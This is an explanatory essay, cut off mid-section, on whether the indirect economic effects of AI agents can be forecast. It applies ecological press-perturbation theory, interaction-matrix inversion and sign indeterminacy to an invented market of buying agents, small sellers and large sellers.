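# Can the indirect effects of many AI agents entering an economy be predicted?

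## Direct, indirect and net effects of a lasting change

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf over many steps, such as buying, setting prices or trading. When many agents enter an economy, they affect the people and firms they deal with and, through them, others they never deal with. Whether anyone can forecast these indirect effects is an open question. Ecologists have studied a similar question since the 1970s. They ask what happens to every other species in a lake if people keep removing or adding one species, and whether knowing which species eat which is enough to work it out. Their answer starts from a few definitions and one formula, which also apply to economies, though imperfectly.

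A chain of this kind has already formed in open-source software. Many developers give their software away and earn money by offering consulting and paid extras to programmers who read the documentation. When an AI coding agent selects and installs the software, the person who asked for the finished program may never learn what went into it. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened at Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for styling web pages. Downloads kept rising, but Tailwind's creator reports that traffic to the documentation has fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. On this account, the agents reduced Tailwind's income indirectly, because fewer programmers visited the documentation. One company's figures cannot rule out other causes, but the explanation is consistent with earlier research cited in the paper, which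 found that access to ChatGPT cut activity on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow by about 25% within six months, relative to platforms whose users had little access to it.

A second path works in the opposite direction, because coding agents also make it easier to build new software from old, which should attract more makers. In Koren and colleagues' economic model, the harmful path outweighs the second if makers earn only from direct contact with users. Fewer packages appear, their average quality drops, and users end up worse off even though each of them works faster. If only professional developers use the agents, and ordinary users still deal with the software themselves, the harmful path disappears and both the number and the quality of packages rise. The agents are equally useful to programmers in both cases, so the difference comes from how they affect makers' contact with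 users.

Retail is at an earlier stage. According to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026), more than half of shoppers used AI to choose what to buy on Black Friday 2026, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150. *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that traffic from shopping agents on one vendor's platform rose fourfold in a month. That figure comes from the vendor and counts visits rather than orders, and everyone shops more in that season.

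### Press and pulse

In 1984 the ecologists Edward Bender, Ted Case and Michael Gilpin distinguished two ways of disturbing a community of species. A pulse perturbation is a single brief change, such as netting a lake for one night, after which the experimenter leaves the system to recover. A press perturbation is a change that the experimenter keeps up, such as netting the lake every week. After a pulse, a stable community returns to where it was, and the question is how long that takes. Under a press, it settles at new levels and stays there while the press lasts. *Sensitivity analysis of coexistence in ecological communities* (Barabás, Pásztor and colleagues, 2014) credits the 1984 work with establishing the standard way to calculate those new levels.

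A press is a lasting change, such as a population of shopping agents that stays in the market. Most of the worry about agents concerns presses rather than pulses, which are temporary changes, such as a shopping agent malfunctioning for a day and ordering ten thousand chairs.

The direct effect of one group on another is its effect on the other's growth or income while all other groups stay fixed. An indirect effect passes through at least one group between them. When a change to one group lasts, its net effect on another is the sum of the direct effect and all the indirect ones, once the system has settled.

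The effect along a path is the product of the effects of its links, so two negative links in a row make a positive effect. *Measures of net effects in signed social and ecological networks* (Gómez-Ambrosi and Calleja-Solanas, 2025) relates this to the saying that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. It also mentions a longer chain that ecologists have traced around ponds. Fish eat dragonfly larvae, adult dragonflies eat the insects that pollinate plants, and those insects help the plants. Two negative links and one positive link multiply to a positive effect, so along this path more fish mean better-pollinated plants on the bank. Where several paths join the same two groups, their effects add, and paths of opposite sign partly or wholly cancel.

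### The interaction matrix and its inverse

To apply this rule to a whole system, we write the direct effects in a table called the interaction matrix, $A$, or, more usually in ecology, the community matrix. The entry $A_{ij}$, in row $i$ and column $j$, is the direct effect of group $j$ on the rate at which group $i$ grows, near a steady state where no group's level is changing. The diagonal entries, which are each group's effect on itself, are normally negative because crowding limits growth. For example, more fish have to share the same food, and more shops have to share the same customers.

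Now let $x$ list how far each group stands from its steady level, and let $p$ list the presses. Montoya, Woodward and colleagues (2009), in *Press perturbations and indirect effects in real food webs*, write a press in just this way, as a small constant that they add to one species' growth equation. Close to the steady state,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Ax + p.$$

Once the system has settled, the left side is zero, and the new levels are

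$$x^{*} = -A^{-1}p.$$

The net-effects matrix is $-A^{-1}$, the negative inverse of the interaction matrix $A$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the long-run change in group $i$ per unit of press on group $j$, including both direct and indirect effects.

One rescaling brings out the connection with paths. Divide each row of $A$ by the strength with which that group limits itself. Every diagonal entry becomes $-1$, so $A = B - I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and $B$ holds only the effects between different groups. Then

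$$-A^{-1} = (I-B)^{-1} = I + B + B^2 + B^3 + \dots$$

$B$ contains the one-step paths, which are the direct effects. Each entry of $B^2$ is the sum over all two-step paths between two groups, each entry of $B^3$ is the same sum for three-step paths, and so on for every higher power. The term $I$ is the push that the pressed group receives from the press itself. Zelnik, Galiana and colleagues (2024), in *How collectively integrated are ecological communities?*, treat the rescaling as essential because without it one-step and two-step effects have different units, so adding them would be meaningless.

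### Three groups in a market

An invented economy makes the arithmetic concrete. All figures are deviations from a baseline. Let $x_1$ be the trade that AI buying agents do, $x_2$ the income of small sellers, $x_3$ the income of large sellers, and $p$ the steady push that brings agents into the market:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = p - x_1$$

$$\frac{dx_3}{dt} = -0.6\,x_1 - x_3$$

$$\frac{dx_2}{dt} = -0.3\,x_1 - 0.7\,x_3 - x_2$$

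The numbers could have the following explanation. Agents cost small sellers some income because software has trouble reading their product pages. Agents cost large sellers more because an agent comparing prices ignores famous names and expensive advertisements. Large sellers also take customers from small ones.

When $p = 1$ and everything has settled, agent trade has risen by 1 and large sellers' income has fallen by 0.6. Small sellers lose 0.3 directly but gain $(-0.7)\times(-0.6) = 0.42$ because their large rivals are weaker. Their net change is $+0.12$, although a forecaster who looked only at the direct link would have predicted a loss.

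If large sellers compete less fiercely with small ones, so that the 0.7 falls to 0.4, the path through large sellers contributes only $+0.24$ and the net effect is $-0.06$. Small sellers now lose instead of gain, even though no link has changed sign or disappeared. The net effect changes sign at a link strength of 0.5, so if the best available estimate is "about 0.5", we can't predict whether small sellers will gain or lose.

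The full net-effects matrix for the original numbers is small enough to print:

| Long-run change in | Press on agent trade | Press on small sellers | Press on large sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trade | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Small sellers' income | +0.12 | 1 | −0.7 |
| Large sellers' income | −0.6 | 0 | 1 |

The zeros occur because this economy has no path from sellers back to agents, or from small sellers to large ones. A subsidy to small sellers would therefore affect no one else. A missing direct link does not guarantee a zero. Without the direct harm of $-0.3$, small sellers would still respond to the agents, by $+0.42$. *Qualitative and quantitative responses to press perturbations in ecological networks* (Giordano and Altafini, 2017) makes the same point about species, where a lasting change to one can affect another it has no direct contact with, provided some path connects them.

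Ecologists call this three-group pattern keystone predation. A predator eats two prey species, one of which would otherwise crowd out the other. By eating the stronger competitor, the predator can help the weaker one more than it harms it directly. Montoya and colleagues looked for such reversals in nine unusually well-measured food webs, from a Scottish estuary, an acid stream in England and seven soils. In 40% of predator-prey links, the predator's net effect on the prey was positive. They calculated this figure by inverting matrices of direct effects, without removing any predators. Some of the entries were estimates, based on body sizes in the estuary and on natural death rates for each species' effect on itself. The 40% is therefore evidence about what realistic sets of direct links imply, and a field experiment might have given a different number. Still, it suggests that the reversal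 in the invented market is not unusual.

### What has to hold for the formula to work

Giordano and Altafini state that the steady state must be stable and the press must be small. A third condition, which is easy to overlook, is that the links keep their strengths while the system adjusts.

Stability means that small disturbances of the levels die away. Barabás and colleagues distinguish this from how much the levels shift under a press. A stable system with close rivals can shift a lot under a modest press. Suppose that two rival groups each limit themselves with strength 1 and harm each other with strength 0.9. The pair is stable, but a press of 1 on the first group raises its level by about 5.3 and lowers the second's by about 4.7. The first group's gain hurts the second, the second's decline helps the first, and the cycle repeats, so the first group's total gain is $1 + 0.81 + 0.66 +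 \dots \approx 5.3$.

If the links are stronger still, the sum over paths may not converge. It converges only when the spectral radius of $B$, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. Zelnik and colleagues show that a community can pass that limit and remain stable. The inverse still gives the right answer, but adding longer and longer chains no longer approaches it. Their simplest case is one consumer and one resource, where the spectral radius $\phi$ grows with the rate at which the consumer attacks the resource. The net effect between the two is proportional to $\phi/(1+\phi^2)$, which rises until $\phi = 1$ and then falls, so past this point a stronger direct link goes with a weaker net effect. Explaining events as "A hurt B, which helped C" can therefore be accurate in a loosely connected system, but it fails in a tightly connected one even when the net effects can be calculated.

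The size of the press matters because the formula is a straight-line approximation, in which ten times the press gives ten times the response. That may be tolerable when agents place one order in 6,150, but it would be a bold assumption if they placed one in three.

In *Characterizing species interactions to understand press perturbations* (2016), Novak, Yeakel and colleagues found that ecologists had used the name "community matrix" for several different matrices, each suited to a different kind of press. Gómez-Ambrosi and Calleja-Solanas match each matrix to its press. One gives the response to a change in a species' total growth rate, another to a change in its growth rate per head, and a third to a change in its carrying capacity, the level it would reach alone. In a market, these changes would correspond roughly to a fixed monthly grant to small sellers, a boost to their percentage growth,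 and an enlargement of the niche they could fill without competitors. An analyst who measures links for one kind of change and applies the answer to another will get wrong numbers, even if the algebra is correct.

### From species to buyers and sellers

Financial economists have already applied much of this ecological framework to markets. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008) compares a trading strategy to a species and the capital behind it to the species' population. The direct effect of one strategy on another is the change in the second's return when the first's capital grows. Crowding also has a counterpart, because as more money follows a strategy, its own trades move prices further against it and it earns less.

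*How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) calculates such a matrix for a simulated market with one stock and one bond. The market has three kinds of investor: value investors, who buy when the price is below their estimate of what the stock is worth; trend followers, who buy what has been rising; and noise traders, who act largely at random. Near the point where all three earn the same return, more money in any one strategy lowered its own returns and raised those of the other two. The effect of more trend-following money on value investors' returns was $+22.4\%$ per unit of relative wealth. When value investors held 55% of the wealth instead of 34%, the same entry was $-1.9\%$, and trend followers had turned from helpers into predators. This happened because the distribution of money changed while the strategies' rules stayed the same, which is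 why the definition of the matrix includes "near a steady state". The simulation is a toy market, as the paper acknowledges, but there is no obvious reason to expect these effects to be more stable in a real one.

In the wider economy, a "species" is any group whose members act enough alike to share a row of the table, such as small sellers, package makers or shopping agents of one type. Deciding how to group them takes judgement. In their soil webs, Montoya and colleagues grouped species that share predators and prey, and an economist might similarly group firms that share suppliers and customers. Abundance becomes a volume of trade, an income or a stock of wealth. The press is the agents' continuing presence, which lasts as long as firms and households keep deploying them.

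How far the effects of this lasting change spread depends on permeability, which *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines as the extent to which events among agents and events in the human economy influence each other. If agents were sealed off from the human economy and traded only among themselves, they would have no direct effect on outside groups, and so no net effect on them. Tomašev and colleagues expect current trends to lead to a large, highly permeable agent economy that nobody designed.

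The comparison with ecology is loose in at least three ways, and the first involves prices. A lion affects zebras by eating them, and one can in principle count the zebras. A buyer who moves a price affects everyone who trades in that good, including people who have never met an agent, so few entries in the table can safely be assumed to be zero. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) considers agents that shop for people and sometimes misjudge what those people want. These mistakes don't affect prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If agents make mistakes in the same direction, prices stop reflecting what people want, and the error affects every buyer and seller who relies on those prices.

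Economies also differ from food webs in having contracts. A year-long supply agreement, for example, can hold a link near zero until the day of renewal. Hadfield and Koh compare the instructions that a designer gives an agent to an incomplete contract, one that cannot cover every case. Because the instructions leave gaps, an observer has to measure an agent's direct effects rather than infer them from its stated purpose.

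The most serious gap in the equations above may be foresight, because nothing in them changes before the press begins. A large seller who expects buying agents next spring can cut prices this autumn. A published forecast can also set off this reaction, which cannot happen with fish. It is uncertain whether agents will anticipate one another in the same way. Hadfield and Koh found little research on what AI systems believe about the beliefs of others.

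### Direction, size, ranking and timing

People who ask whether such effects are predictable may be asking about different things. They may want to know the direction of an effect (whether a group gains or loses), its size (by how much), the ranking of groups from most to least affected, or the timing (when the change arrives).

Predictions of direction, size, ranking and timing can fail separately. In the invented market, the cut from 0.7 to 0.4 reverses the direction of the change for small sellers and shifts its size by 0.18. The ranking stays the same, because large sellers move by 0.6 in both versions, several times as much as small ones. Either version would be enough for a regulator who only needed to know whom to watch, but not for a small shopkeeper deciding whether to sign a lease. The formula $-A^{-1}p$ gives where the economy ends up but not when it gets there, and small sellers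 may lose before they gain along the way.

A forecaster can take one of four positions. The most pessimistic is that rough knowledge of the direct effects is not enough to predict even the direction of many net effects. The studies reviewed by Barabás and colleagues support this view, since they found large ecological communities highly sensitive to lasting changes. The second, more hopeful position is that links differ so much in strength that a few strong ones decide most outcomes, so a forecaster can measure those and neglect the rest. The third is to forecast totals, such as the combined income of all sellers, instead of outcomes for single groups. Totals may stay predictable even as income shifts between groups. The fourth is that AI agents change the links between other parties, so a matrix of links measured before the agents arrived no longer describes the economy.

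## The case that net effects cannot be predicted from direct ones

Suppose a forecaster has a complete list of the groups in an economy and knows which groups affect which others. She also knows whether each direct effect is a gain or a loss, and can estimate its strength to within a factor of about three. Few real forecasters know that much. Pessimists about forecasting claim that she will still often be unable to say whether a given group gains or loses in the long run. This is sign indeterminacy, in which the known facts are compatible with both answers.

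The ecologist Peter Yodzis made this case for food webs in 1988, in *The indeterminacy of ecological interactions as perceived through perturbation experiments*. He took the feeding links of real food webs as given and drew the strength of each link at random from a plausible range, as if it were known only to within an order of magnitude. He inverted the resulting matrix to find the long-run response to a press (a sustained change to one species), then repeated the calculation with new strengths. If a species rose in nearly every draw, rough knowledge of the strengths was enough to predict its direction, but often the direction varied between draws. Attayde and Hansson (2001), in *Press perturbation experiments and the indeterminacy of ecological interactions*, report that Yodzis found the direction of long-term outcomes highly indeterminate, and even which species would respond most. They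 also repeat his warning not to assume that more predators will mean fewer prey.

Montoya and colleagues quantified that warning by calculating that the net effect reversed the direct one in 40% of predator-prey links, ranging from 22% in one of the soils to 46% in the English stream. A forecaster who assumed that predators always reduce their prey would have been wrong about two links in five, which is not much better than tossing a coin. Reversals were more common where the direct effect was weak, presumably because other paths can outweigh a weak effect more easily.

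The 40% shows only that a direct effect is a poor guide to the net effect between the same two species. Montoya and colleagues themselves think prediction is possible for anyone with good estimates of the key strengths. Yodzis's claim goes further. His forecaster uses every direct effect and inverts the matrix correctly, but still fails because her numbers are rough.

Predicting net effects in larger networks requires more precise estimates of how strongly each pair interacts. In *Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge*, Novak, Wootton and colleagues (2011) found, using real and simulated networks of various sizes, that precise estimates are already needed at about 25 pairwise interactions. An economy divided into ten groups has 45 possible pairs, so it would reach this point if a little over half of them interacted, and ten groups would be a very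 coarse description of any real economy. However, the study also found that even poor estimates of strength gave more reliable predictions, on average, than knowing only whether each effect was positive or negative.

### Opposing paths and small remainders

A net effect is the sum of direct and indirect effects, and it is hard to predict when these are large and have opposite signs. In the previous section's invented market, small sellers lose 0.3 directly and gain 0.42 indirectly, for a net gain of 0.12. If the true direct loss is 0.45, they have a net loss of 0.03.

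Larger networks have far more paths. If every group directly affects every other, an economy of five groups has 16 paths from one given group to another that visit no group twice, and an economy of ten groups has 109,601. Long paths usually have weak effects because each step multiplies the effect by another fraction, but there are very many of them, and some carry gains while others carry losses.

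Koslicki and Novak (2017), in *Exact probabilities for the indeterminacy of complex networks*, worked out exactly when an error in one link reverses a prediction. Let $N$ be the net-effects matrix that the forecaster has calculated, and suppose that the true direct effect of group $l$ on group $k$ differs from her estimate by $\varepsilon$. In this notation, the true effect on group $i$ of a press on group $j$ is

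$$N'_{ij} = N_{ij} + \frac{N_{ik}\,\varepsilon\,N_{lj}}{1-\varepsilon N_{lk}}.$$

The numerator, read from right to left, shows how the error reaches $i$. The press on $j$ changes $l$, the misjudged link passes an extra $\varepsilon$ times that change to $k$, and $k$ affects $i$. The denominator accounts for any feedback from $k$ to $l$. The predicted direction is wrong if the added term has the opposite sign to $N_{ij}$ and is larger in magnitude. In the invented market, weakening the effect of large sellers on small ones from $-0.7$ to $-0.4$ makes $\varepsilon = 0.3$, and the formula gives $0.12 + 1 \times 0.3 \times (-0.6) = -0.06$, the same reversal as before.

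Koslicki and Novak applied their result to two communities of four species that differ in one feeding relationship. In the first, each species eats only the one below it. An error in the strength of a link cannot reverse any of the 16 net effects, as long as the link keeps its sign. In the second, the top predator also eats the species two steps below it. The top predator therefore harms that species directly but also helps it indirectly, by eating its other predator.

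This one addition makes the predictions fragile. If the top predator's benefit from its extra prey is 0.005 instead of 0.045, two of the 16 net effects reverse. One is the bottom species' response to a steady addition of its own kind, which changes from $-12.05$ to $+0.68$, even though the misjudged link connects two other species. When Koslicki and Novak tried plausible errors in one link at a time, about 7% of the predicted directions in this community were wrong on average. That rate is modest, but a real forecaster has errors in every link at once. In the simple chain, extreme errors in the links distorted the sizes of net effects about twice as much as in the other community, so a forecaster can be sure of an effect's direction and still be badly wrong about its size.

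### Patterns that the system barely resists

Inverting a matrix can also magnify errors. Each eigenvalue of the interaction matrix is the rate at which one pattern of deviations grows or, if the eigenvalue is negative, dies away. If an eigenvalue is near zero, the system barely resists that pattern, so a small steady push in its direction moves the system a long way. The eigenvalues of the inverse are the reciprocals of the original ones, so an eigenvalue near zero becomes a very large one.

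*Predicting global community properties from uncertain estimates of interaction strengths* (Barabás and Allesina, 2017) gives the example of an eigenvalue that an ecologist has measured as $-0.01$ per year, give or take 0.02. Its reciprocal is either below $-33.3$ years or above 100 years, and a small measurement error can move it from one range to the other. An ecologist who is sure that the community is stable can rule out the positive values, because a positive eigenvalue would make it unstable. The response could still be any size from 33 upwards.

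The two rivals from the previous section, who harm each other with strength 0.9, show how a small error in a direct effect can greatly change the net effects. The eigenvalue is $-1.9$ for both rising together, but only $-0.1$ for one rising while the other falls. If the true strength is 0.95, a press of 1 on the first rival raises it by 10.3 instead of 5.3 and lowers the second by 9.7 instead of 4.7, so an error of 0.05 in the link nearly doubles the response.

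The example can also include a supplier who sells to both rivals and whose income changes by 0.5 for each unit of change in either. When the rivals harm each other with the original strength of 0.9, the supplier gains 2.63 from the first rival's growth and loses 2.37 from the second's decline, for a net gain of 0.26. If the supplier's dependence on the second rival is actually 0.6 rather than 0.5, it loses 0.21 overall. The same error would hardly matter if the rivals harmed each other with a strength of only 0.1, because the supplier would gain about 0.45 with a dependence of 0.5 and 0.44 with a dependence of 0.6.

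Barabás and Allesina give a reason to expect large natural communities to have eigenvalues near zero, though they aren't certain of it. Natural communities contain many rare species, and a small disturbance could drive a rare species extinct. A community that close to losing species must be near a threshold at which one of its eigenvalues reaches zero. The argument might also apply to economies, since many markets have a large number of small sellers who are close to shutting down. But it would need separate evidence, because a closed shop, unlike an extinct species, may reopen under another name.

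### The invented market with rough estimates

Suppose that the forecaster knows the three link strengths in the invented market only to within an order of magnitude. To represent this, multiply each strength by an independent random factor between 0.316 and 3.16, whose logarithm is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. Call the factors $a$ for the agents' effect on small sellers, $b$ for their effect on large sellers, and $c$ for the effect of large sellers on small ones. Small sellers gain when $0.42\,bc > 0.3\,a$, or

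$$\log_{10} b + \log_{10} c - \log_{10} a > -0.146.$$

The left side is the sum of three independent quantities, each spread evenly between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. The probability that it exceeds $-0.146$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{3}{4}(0.146) - \tfrac{1}{3}(0.146)^3 \approx 0.61.$$

Small sellers therefore gain in about 61% of draws. Even with a correct map of the economy and every sign right, the forecaster's best guess beats a coin toss by only 11 percentage points. She does somewhat better at ranking, since large sellers' income changes by more than small sellers' in about 74% of draws. To be certain whether small sellers gain or lose, she would need to know every strength to within about 12%.

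These figures are for two paths of similar strength. If the path through large sellers were ten times as strong as the direct one, the same rough knowledge would give the right direction of the net effect in 98% of draws. The pessimistic case is therefore weaker when link strengths are very unequal. Iles and Novak (2016) found this in *Complexity Increases Predictability in Allometrically Constrained Food Webs*, using simulated food webs whose link strengths depended on body size.

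### The same limit in economics

Economists met this problem before ecologists did. In comparative statics, they compare an economy's steady state before and after a lasting change, which ecologists call a press. Loop analysis is an ecological method for predicting the response to a press from the signs of the links alone, and *On the History of Ecosystem Dynamical Modeling* (2023) traces it to the economics of the 1920s.

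Economists wanted to reason from the signs of effects because their theories often predict an effect's direction but not its size. If more people want umbrellas and nothing else changes, both the price and the number sold go up. If the cost of making umbrellas rises at the same time, the price still goes up, but sales may rise or fall. To know which, an economist has to measure how strongly buyers and makers respond.

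Paul Samuelson, in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), doubted that the signs of direct effects alone would determine many net effects in larger systems. Solving for a long-run response means expanding determinants, and the determinant of a system with $n$ groups is a sum of up to $n!$ products. Signs are enough only if all the nonzero products have the same sign. Three groups give at most six products, but ten can give 3,628,800. To narrow the possibilities, Samuelson looked to further assumptions, such as that the economy is stable or that firms maximise profit. These help with some problems but leave others unresolved.

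In *The Scope of Qualitative Economics* (1962), Kelvin Lancaster looked for the patterns of signs that do determine an answer, and these are very restrictive. In 1965 James Quirk and Richard Ruppert asked which patterns guarantee that a system is stable whatever the strengths of its links. Their conditions rule out any two groups that harm each other, so a street with two competing bakeries does not meet them. The invented market meets them because large sellers harm small ones without being harmed in return, and no effect comes back to the group where it began. It is stable at any link strengths, but its signs are consistent with either a gain or a loss for small sellers.

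In some networks, the signs of the direct effects are enough to predict the direction of every long-run response. Giordano and Altafini prove this for a class that includes mutualistic networks, where species only help each other, so every indirect path has a positive effect and no effects cancel out. Similarly, in an economy where all goods are substitutes for one another, a lasting shift of spending from savings into one good raises every price. An economy in which sellers compete with each other and also depend on shared suppliers and customers will rarely fit either case.

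### Whether better data would help

Markets are easier to observe than ponds, and an online marketplace can record every purchase an agent makes. Pessimists can still argue that this data may not make the estimates precise, because the number of links grows quickly as more groups are added. Barabás and Allesina point out that a community of 100 species has 1,000 interactions to measure if its connectance is 0.1, meaning that a tenth of all possible direct links are present. They consider measuring them all impossible in practice, even without demanding accuracy. An economy divided into 100 groups would have at least as many links if prices connect groups that never deal with each other.

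Purchase records also don't isolate the direct effects in the matrix. A direct effect is one group's effect on another when all other groups stay fixed, but sales are recorded while everyone is adjusting at once. A marketplace could have perfect records of small sellers' falling income and still be unable to tell how much of the fall came from agents and how much from large rivals cutting their prices.

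Even an accurate measurement may soon be out of date. Attayde and Hansson write that the strengths and directions of ecological interactions vary greatly in time and space. If a link's strength varies by 30% from one season to the next, measuring last season's value to within 1% doesn't give the forecaster the 12% accuracy she needs in the invented market. Iles and Novak note that real ecosystems are also much more complex than the food webs ecologists have drawn of them. Every group missing from a food web removes paths from the calculation, and measuring the known links more accurately doesn't restore them.

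The best answer to the pessimists is that a forecaster doesn't need equal precision everywhere. In *How to predict community responses to perturbations* (2013), Aufderheide, Rudolf and colleagues accept that the effort needed to understand a food web grows quickly with its complexity. But they show, in model food webs, that rough data are enough to identify the species that matter most to the predictions. Researchers can then measure those species carefully, recalculate, and choose what to measure next. The most valuable measurements were the death rates and feeding rates of long-lived top predators with varied diets.

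Aufderheide and colleagues also applied their model to Gatun Lake in Panama, where the arrival of a predatory fish, the peacock bass, had changed the food web. The model used link strengths based on simple scaling rules instead of direct observation, and it predicted the wrong direction of change for three of 12 groups. The researchers suspect that inaccurate strengths caused the errors, as both sides would expect. Their method considerably reduces the effort of making a forecast, but it can't help with links that keep changing or that nobody has noticed.

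### How far the argument reaches

Sign indeterminacy is a limit on what the forecaster knows. In Yodzis's food webs, each set of link strengths produced a definite response, and the uncertainty came from not knowing which set was correct. Someone can therefore learn a net effect without measuring any links, by making the change and waiting to see the result.

Attayde and Hansson ran a similar experiment in a lake. They put three perch into each of four plastic enclosures, left four others without fish, and compared the plankton after 14 and 28 days. Most of the effects on plankton had no clear direction, meaning that neither direction had a probability of at least 90%. Some of this uncertainty may have come from the experiment itself, because there were only four enclosures of each kind and, as Attayde and Hansson acknowledge, 28 days is shorter than Yodzis recommended for long-term effects.

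The argument also applies only to the level at which each group finally settles. It doesn't rule out forecasts of how the economy will move in the first few weeks, or of totals across many groups. In the random draws for the invented market, small sellers lose in about 39% of cases, but the combined income of small and large sellers falls in about 85%.

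## The case that a few strong links decide most outcomes

In the invented market, the forecaster does little better than a coin toss because the direct and indirect paths are about equally strong. But strengths multiply along a path, so one weak link is enough to make the whole path unimportant. If large sellers hardly competed with small ones, so that the link between them had a strength of 0.07 rather than 0.7, the path through large sellers would add only $0.6 \times 0.07 = 0.042$ to small sellers' income, against a direct loss of 0.3. Small sellers would then lose in more than 95% of draws, even if the forecaster knew every strength only to within an order of magnitude.

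Most links in food webs seem to be weak. *Potter Cove's Heavyweights* (2024) estimates the strengths of 649 feeding links in an Antarctic cove and reports that a high proportion are weak and only a few are strong. If economies are similar, effects will fade along most indirect paths, and a forecaster can concentrate on the few strong links.

### Food webs built from body sizes

Iles and Novak tested whether this pattern makes large food webs easier to predict. They simulated 5,000 webs that started with 10 to 60 species. They based the strength of each link on how much each animal weighs, whereas Yodzis had drawn it at random.

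They first generated a map of who eats whom, with a connectance between 0.05 and 0.35. Every plant had a body mass of 1. Animals received masses from measured ratios between predators and their prey. A typical invertebrate plant-eater was about 4.5 times as heavy as its food, and for the cold-blooded vertebrates higher up the typical factor was about 540 per level. An animal's metabolic rate per gram then followed the rule

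$$x_i = a_i M_i^{-1/4},$$

where $M_i$ is its body mass and $a_i$ is a constant for its type. Of two animals of the same type, one that is 10,000 times heavier burns energy per gram at a tenth of the rate. The most that an animal could eat was ten times its metabolic rate. Iles and Novak ran each web until its populations settled, removed the species that had died out, and calculated the interaction matrix of the rest.

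They treated this matrix as the truth and made 1,000 corrupted copies of it for each web, as if a forecaster had misjudged every link. Each link's strength in a copy was too high or too low by a random factor of up to ten. They then inverted each copy and calculated the average share of net effects that had the correct sign, which would be 50% by random guessing.

Predictability fell as the errors grew and webs gained species, as earlier studies had found. But among webs of similar size, those with more links were more predictable, and this advantage was greatest in the largest webs.

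This is surprising because more links also mean more indirect paths. Part of the explanation is that a predator with many kinds of prey takes less of each, so most of its links are weak. Larger webs also divide a limited supply of energy among more species. As webs gained species and links, the typical link became several orders of magnitude weaker relative to the strongest ones.

When few links are strong, indirect effects fade quickly along long paths, because a path is strong only if all its links are. If one link in 20 is strong and the strong ones are scattered at random, only one two-step path in 400 has only strong links, and only one three-step path in 8,000. Higher connectance also makes two species more likely to affect each other directly, and a direct effect can outweigh many weak indirect ones.

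Iles and Novak checked this explanation in two ways. First, they rebuilt the net effects by adding paths one length at a time, starting with direct links alone. Paths of five links or fewer settled the sign of more than 80% of net effects, and direct links alone gave the right sign more often in highly connected webs. Second, they kept each web's pattern of links but replaced the strengths with values from other webs. Predictability rose when the new strengths came from larger and more connected webs, so the mix of strengths affects predictability even when the pattern of links stays the same.

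A forecaster can use this mix. When Iles and Novak removed the error from the strongest 5% of links, predictability in complex webs improved considerably, even though every other link could still be wrong by a factor of ten. In earlier simulations by Novak and colleagues, where link strengths did not depend on the web's size, even knowing the strongest half of the links exactly made little difference.

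In the original version of the invented market, measuring the strongest link exactly raises the forecaster's chance of predicting the right direction for small sellers only from 61% to 64%. In the version with one weak link, it raises her chance from 95% to 99%, but her forecast was already reliable without the measurement.

Measuring only the strongest 5% of links can still be a lot of work. A food web of 60 species with a connectance of 0.35 has 1,260 feeding links, so a forecaster would need to measure more than 60 of them carefully. She would also have to know which links are strongest before measuring them. Ecologists can use body size to make a first guess.

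Iles and Novak acknowledge a more serious limit. Predictions for large webs with few links remained only slightly better than a coin flip, and ecologists think real webs become sparser as they gain species. Iles and Novak suggest that large webs may be somewhat less sparse than they appear, because weak links are hard to observe and large webs should have more of them. That's plausible, but it means their most encouraging result depends on links that ecologists haven't yet found.

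Field experiments partly support this. Iles and Novak cite a 1995 review of 18 food webs on rocky shores, in which indirect effects accounted for 22% to 68% of the change after an experimenter intervened. Larger webs had more indirect effects, but their total influence was no greater. We would expect this if effects fade along long paths, although a 68% share is enough to overturn many predictions based on direct effects.

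### Removing a species, in simulations and in live insects

The strongest press on a species is to remove it. In *Simple prediction of interaction strengths in complex food webs*, Berlow, Dunne and colleagues (2009) removed one species at a time from 600 simulated webs of 10 to 30 species. They recorded 254,032 effects of one species' loss on another and compared them with 90 attributes of the species, links and webs.

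Three quantities were enough to predict the effects well: the total mass of each of the two populations, and the body mass of an individual of the removed species. A forecaster can measure all three without knowing who eats whom. On average, the predictions were also more accurate in webs with more species. But Berlow and colleagues, like Iles and Novak, assumed that body size governs feeding, so the agreement between the two studies does not confirm that assumption.

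An experiment with live insects found the opposite effect of complexity. Jonsson, Kaartinen and colleagues (2018), in *Predictive power of food web models based on body size decreases with trophic complexity*, varied the number and size of predators in small enclosed communities. The prey were aphids, and the predators came from four insect species, according to *More predators in food webs weakens predictive ability of single trait models*, a summary by the researchers' university. Body size explained 92% of the variation in interaction strength in the simplest communities, but its predictive power fell as the communities became more complex. The model also consistently overestimated the strengths.

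Jonsson and colleagues linked these errors to indirect effects from changes in behaviour. For instance, a predator may hunt less when another predator is near, even if the number of prey stays the same. Wootton, Curtsdotter and colleagues (2022) likewise conclude that models need traits besides body size, and that effects unrelated to feeding can greatly change how several predators and their prey affect one another.

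The experiment had only four predators, so it can't show what happens in a large web of 60 species. But it deserves more weight on behaviour than Iles and Novak's simulations, in which no animal hunts differently because a rival is nearby. The simulations show that complexity helps prediction if body size determines the links, but the insect experiment suggests that body size determines them less reliably as complexity grows.

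### Finding the links that matter

A forecaster without a rule like body size needs another way to decide what to measure. Aufderheide and colleagues give each species two scores. Its influence is how far the other species move when a press acts on it, and its sensitivity is how far it moves when a press acts on others. Both come from the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the interaction matrix:

$$\text{influence}_i = \log\Big(-\sum_k \frac{|w_i^{(k)}|}{\lambda_k}\Big), \qquad \text{sensitivity}_i = \log\Big(-\sum_k \frac{|v_i^{(k)}|}{\lambda_k}\Big).$$

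Here $w_i^{(k)}$ is how strongly a push on species $i$ sets off pattern $k$, and $v_i^{(k)}$ is how much species $i$ moves in that pattern. The patterns that the system barely resists add most to both scores.

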